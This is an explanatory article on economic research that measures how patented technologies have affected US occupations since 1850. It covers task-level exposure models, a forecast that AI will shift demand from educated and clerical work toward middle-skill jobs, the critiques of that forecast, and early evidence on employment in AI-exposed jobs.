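The labels began as an assumption, and the opposite effects on employment support them. These effects also qualify the earlier conclusion that exposure is mainly bad for employment, because some inventions that closely resemble an occupation's work increase demand for that work.

Both labor-saving and labor-augmenting technology reduced existing workers' earnings, but for different reasons. Labor-saving technology hurt workers of all ages and pay levels similarly, and job loss accounted for about half of the effect. The losses from labor-augmenting technology fell mainly on older and better-paid workers. Earnings fell by 4.6% among the top 5% of earners in an occupation and industry. Kogan and his coauthors think these workers' skills were suited to the previous technology, while new entrants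 had the skills for the new one. The evidence on entrants is less certain because the sample is small and people choose which jobs to enter.

Innovation also helped workers whose own tasks were not closely related to it. When an industry's overall exposure rose by one standard deviation, its workers earned about 2.5% more over five years, after accounting for their own exposure. A worker's total gain or loss therefore depends on both their own exposure and their industry's.

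No comparable split exists for the first two waves. The worker data begin around 1980, and the division into routine and non-routine tasks relies on modern job descriptions.

### New kinds of work

Kogan and colleagues concede that the index misses the jobs that technology creates. They designed it to measure how technology replaces existing tasks, and they point to research by Autor, Anna Salomons and Seegmiller as a step toward measuring new ones.

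That research became *New Frontiers* (2022), which Caroline Chin also coauthored. The four economists built on the same patent-matching method and used the job descriptions people wrote on census forms to study where new work comes from. They found that most US employment in 2018 was in job specialties introduced after 1940. New work emerged faster in occupations where inventions complemented what workers produced, and more slowly where inventions automated their tasks.

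## What does the pattern suggest about computing and AI?

The long-run series suggests that educated workers could be the next to lose ground to technology. The argument runs as follows:

1. Computing brought technology exposure closer to cognitive work and college-educated occupations.
2. Exposed occupations have tended to lose employment share.
3. AI performs cognitive tasks.
4. Educated workers may therefore be next.

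The argument is reasonable, but the series alone cannot support it. The data end in 2002, so they cover the spread of computing up to then but not modern AI. Even at the end of the series, occupations with less educated workers were still slightly more exposed than those with college-educated workers.

High exposure also did not always mean fewer jobs. Liu and colleagues measured the exposure of each occupation's manual, cognitive and interpersonal tasks separately and compared it with the occupation's later employment, relative to other occupations:

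| Exposed tasks | 1910–1970 | 1960–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Employment fell | Employment fell |
| Cognitive | Employment rose | Employment fell |
| Interpersonal | No clear link | No clear link |

Before computers, technology seems to have mostly helped people who did cognitive work, as a calculating machine helps an accountant. The later reversal supports the argument about AI. But over ten years, the estimated effect for cognitive tasks was only about half that for manual tasks, and the 20-year estimates are less certain.

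Interpersonal work may be less safe from AI than it was from earlier technology. Its exposure was low because few patents resembled it, but AI systems can now hold conversations. Liu and colleagues' interpersonal category includes selling, teaching and giving advice, and AI can do at least part of each. The lack of a clear link between exposure and employment also offers little reassurance, because the estimates are too imprecise to rule out large losses.

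### What Kogan and his coauthors predicted

Kogan and colleagues predicted in the October 2023 version of their worker-level paper that AI would mainly displace office and administrative workers and, to some extent, production and transportation workers. They thought it could greatly raise earnings in some other jobs, such as personal financial advising, if workers' existing skills kept most of their value. They called these estimates "highly speculative".

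Kogan and his coauthors asked ChatGPT whether AI could do each task without human intervention or would need a lot of it, according to Kellogg Insight's *When New Technology Arrives, Who Wins and Who Loses?* (2024). Customer service representatives and medical transcriptionists ranked among the workers AI was most likely to assist. That ranking looks doubtful now that AI can transcribe speech and answer many customers' questions by itself.

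Kogan and colleagues make no prediction about AI in the abstract or conclusion of their November 2025 revision. The most detailed forecast comes from a paper by Liu and colleagues, which Kogan did not coauthor.

### Measuring exposure task by task

The original series compares each patent with an occupation's whole description. Liu and colleagues instead matched patents to individual tasks, so they could tell whether a technology reached all of a job or only part of it. Their generated task lists have about 14 tasks per occupation in each decade.

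A task counts as exposed to a patent if the similarity between them is in the top 5% for that decade. The task's exposure is the share of all patents over the next 10 or 20 years that pass this threshold. Liu and colleagues then calculated each occupation's mean exposure, which is the average across its tasks, and its concentration, which is the variance and shows how unevenly the exposure is spread.

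The table shows two invented technologies that affect a job with four tasks:

| Technology | Exposure of the four tasks | Mean | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Narrow | 20%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 5% | 0.0075 |

A measure that recorded only the average would treat the two technologies as the same.

Unlike the original series, this measure captures the direction of innovation but not its amount. If patents of every kind doubled, the shares would stay the same. Liu and colleagues partly compensate by also estimating the effect on employment separately for each decade.

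### Why automating part of a job can help workers

The paper's model is a simplified version of one by Menaka Hampole, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller. It treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks, and new technology as a fall in the price of the equipment or software that can do some of them. Cheaper equipment affects demand for the workers in several ways:

- Employers use it in place of people for the automated tasks.
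- The occupation's work becomes cheaper, so employers want more of it.
- Workers spend the time they save on their other tasks.
- The whole industry becomes more productive, and may sell more and hire more.

When a technology can do most of a job, replacement usually outweighs the gains. Automatic telephone exchanges took over so much of the operators' work that few other tasks were left for them to move to. Software that fills in expense reports does only a small part of an academic economist's job. If the reports took 10 of the economist's 40 working hours, the software would leave a third more time for research and teaching, and universities might then want more economists.

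Liu and colleagues turn this into an equation they can estimate:

employment growth = β × mean exposure + γ × concentration + δ × industry innovation + other factors

The model implies that β is negative if replacement outweighs the extra demand for cheaper work, and that γ is positive because concentrated exposure leaves workers more tasks to move to.

The census data fit both predictions. A one-standard-deviation increase in mean exposure was associated with 11 to 13 percentage points less employment growth over a decade. With mean exposure held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration was associated with 6 to 7 points more growth. Faster growth in an industry's patents was also associated with more employment there, by about 8 to 11 points per standard deviation.

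Occupations with high mean exposure also tend to have concentrated exposure, so the two effects partly cancel. When Liu and colleagues left concentration out of the equation, a one-standard-deviation increase in mean exposure was associated with a decline of only 6 to 7 points.

The evidence that concentration protects jobs is weaker than the evidence that exposure reduces them. When Liu and colleagues accounted for how much manual and cognitive work each occupation initially involved, the estimated effect of concentration fell sharply and became imprecise.

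The estimates for 1880 to 1920 were close to zero, which adds to the doubts about job losses in the first wave. Liu and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including mass immigration, railroads that opened new markets, and inconsistent occupation codes. Most of their later analysis therefore starts in 1910.

### Who gained in the twentieth century?

Liu and colleagues used these estimates to work out how much of the change in employment since 1910 technology could account for. They found that it favored occupations with more educated, better-paid and more female workforces. The table gives the gaps in annual growth of employment share from 1910 to 2020, in percentage points:

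| Comparison | Actual gap | Gap predicted from technology | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most educated fifth over least educated fifth | 3.1 | 1.1 | 35% |
| High-skill over middle-skill | 2.1 | 0.9 | 43% |
| Low-skill services over middle-skill | 1.7 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Most female fifth over most male fifth | 1.6 | 0.8 | 48% |

Middle-skill jobs, which here means production, transportation and construction work, lost ground to low-paid services as well as to managers, professionals and technicians, so technology did not simply favor higher-paid jobs. This pattern is called job polarization. Liu and colleagues find signs of it as early as 1910 to 1960, decades before the usual starting date of about 1980.

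Technology favored educated workers over manual workers even as educated workers' exposure rose, partly because manual work remained more exposed. According to *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the manual share of exposure fell from about 88% in 1850 to 60% in 2010, while the cognitive share rose from about 8% to 36%.

Cognitive exposure was associated with job growth until computers arrived. Once it began to predict job losses, the advantage of educated occupations shrank. Technology added about 1.2 points a year to their relative growth between 1950 and 1990, but 0.9 points between 1980 and 2020. This fits the narrowing education gap in the original series, although the advantage had not reversed by 2020.

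### The AI forecast

Liu and colleagues predict that AI will reverse the pattern. They used their model to simulate ten years of AI progress from 2024, and had to assume which tasks AI would replace.

They based this on specific vocational preparation, a US government measure of how long a typical worker needs to learn a job. In the main forecast, AI can fully replace cognitive tasks that need less than a year of preparation. Cognitive tasks that need one to five years are half exposed. Those that need more than five years are not exposed, and neither are manual and interpersonal tasks. Altogether, about a third of tasks are exposed.

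They also assumed that the cost of AI will fall by 14% a year, as the price of computers did between 1984 and 2015. At that rate, AI would cost less than a quarter as much after ten years. They used the employment effects of technology since 1910 to estimate how readily employers would replace people with AI.

Demand for middle-skill occupations is forecast to rise by 0.29 to 0.85 percentage points a year relative to white-collar work, depending on the kind. Demand for the most male-dominated occupations is forecast to rise by 0.53 points a year relative to the most female-dominated ones.

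Liu and colleagues also ran three alternative scenarios. One leaves out new products that AI might help companies create. Another replaces their assumption about tasks with a published measure of exposure to generative AI by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. The last lets industries that become more productive expand at the expense of others. The figures are the yearly change in demand for the first group relative to the second, in percent:

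| Comparison | Main forecast | No new products | Eloundou measure | Productive industries expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most educated vs. least educated fifth | −0.65 | −0.71 | −1.21 | −0.63 |
| Managers vs. middle-skill | −0.59 | −0.70 | −1.05 | −0.59 |
| Sales and professionals vs. middle-skill | −0.29 | −0.42 | −0.82 | −0.28 |
| Clerical and technical vs. middle-skill | −0.85 | −0.95 | −1.12 | −0.85 |
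| Most female vs. most male fifth | −0.53 | −0.57 | −0.56 | −0.54 |

These numbers are relative, so they do not predict how many jobs AI will create or destroy. If demand for construction workers grew by 1% a year, the main forecast would be consistent with demand for managers growing by about 0.4%. The yearly differences are modest but add up. A gap of 0.85% a year would leave clerical and technical work about 8% behind after a decade.

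The effect has the same direction in all four scenarios, but this is weaker support than it seems because they all assume that AI replaces workers in the exposed tasks. Much of the effect's estimated size comes from the historical data, and the reversal comes mainly from the choice of tasks. The historical estimates also come from a period when most of the exposed work was manual, so applying them to AI means assuming that it will affect offices much as machinery affected factories.

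The five-year cutoff already looks too cautious, since current AI models do some expert work that takes more than five years to learn. Only about 5% of tasks are above the cutoff, but raising it would probably worsen the outlook for professionals.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The model includes no new tasks and does not allow AI to be labor-augmenting. Its prediction of smaller pay differences covers only income from work. Total income could still become more unequal if few people own the companies that profit from AI.

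### Criticisms and replies

The Brookings Institution published the paper with comments by the economists William Kerr and Christina Patterson and a summary of the discussion that followed.

Kerr's main objection is that the forecast treats AI as purely cognitive. Companies are investing heavily in combining AI with robots, which could expose the manual jobs predicted to gain. Self-driving vehicles, for example, would affect transportation, one of the three middle-skill groups. If this happens quickly, the forecast could be wrong about both who gains and how much.

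He also doubts that anyone can predict the effects of a major technology from a list of tasks. In the mid-2000s, an observer might have guessed that people would use smartphones for payments and navigation, but few would have guessed that ride-sharing would be their largest effect on work.

Patterson questions whether concentration measures what the model assumes it does. She asked a language model to list the tasks of a 1920s telephone operator, and it gave 12, including plugging in cords and watching lights. Most were parts of one core task, connecting calls, so an automatic exchange appears to affect many tasks when it eliminated only one. Exposure may look concentrated mainly when a technology affects minor tasks.

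If so, employment in those occupations may have held up because technology did not change the core tasks. That would weaken support for the model's more hopeful explanation, that workers moved to other tasks. Workers whose core tasks are automated by AI could then have less protection than the model implies.

Schmidt replied that the lists probably break important tasks into more pieces, which gives those tasks more weight. Papanikolaou added that they had found similar results in another study that used official ratings of each task's importance. This answers part of the criticism, but recent ratings cannot show how important each task was in 1920.

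Michèle Tertilt was surprised by the prediction for women, because many are teachers, nurses and childcare workers, whose jobs seem hard to automate. Papanikolaou said the result comes from the large number of women in clerical and administrative work. The prediction is therefore more about office jobs than about women's work in general.

Other participants wanted a forecast of total employment. Adrien Auclert and David Romer suggested adding assumptions about how many people would be willing to work at different wages. Papanikolaou replied that this was possible but the assumptions would be hard to justify.

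### Employment in AI-exposed jobs so far

The forecast covers the decade after 2024, so current studies can test its reasoning better than its numbers. Schmidt coauthored the closest test, a study of AI adoption from 2010 to 2023. MIT Sloan reports that when AI could do most of the tasks in a role, the role's share of employment within a company fell by about 14%. When AI affected only a few tasks, employment in the role could grow.

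These results fit the model but do not clearly support the forecast. The employment share of highly exposed roles near the top of the pay scale grew by about 3% over five years. In the Brookings discussion, Schmidt said that productivity gains from the first wave of AI appeared large enough to offset the direct job losses. But most of the study period came before ChatGPT's release in 2022, so newer systems could have different effects.

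CBS News' *New study sheds light on what kinds of workers are losing jobs* reports a study by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They found that since 2022, employment among early-career workers in the fields most exposed to AI has fallen 13% relative to more experienced workers in the same fields and workers in less exposed fields.

Early evidence suggests that younger workers suffer more than older ones. Liu and colleagues had expected the opposite, because younger workers can learn new skills more easily and have more reason to. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) offer a possible explanation, which is that companies that adopt generative AI may need fewer junior workers because it takes over their tasks. This would fit the assumption that AI first replaces tasks that need little training, since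 junior workers probably do more of them.

There is also evidence that total employment has held up. According to an article in ProMarket, payroll data from large employers miss jobs at new firms and workers who move between companies. The article reports net employment gains in government data that cover whole sectors, despite losses in some occupations that AI can automate. Both findings can be true because the Stanford study compares groups of workers, while the sector data count all jobs. Liu and colleagues forecast relative demand, so growth in total employment would not contradict their forecast.
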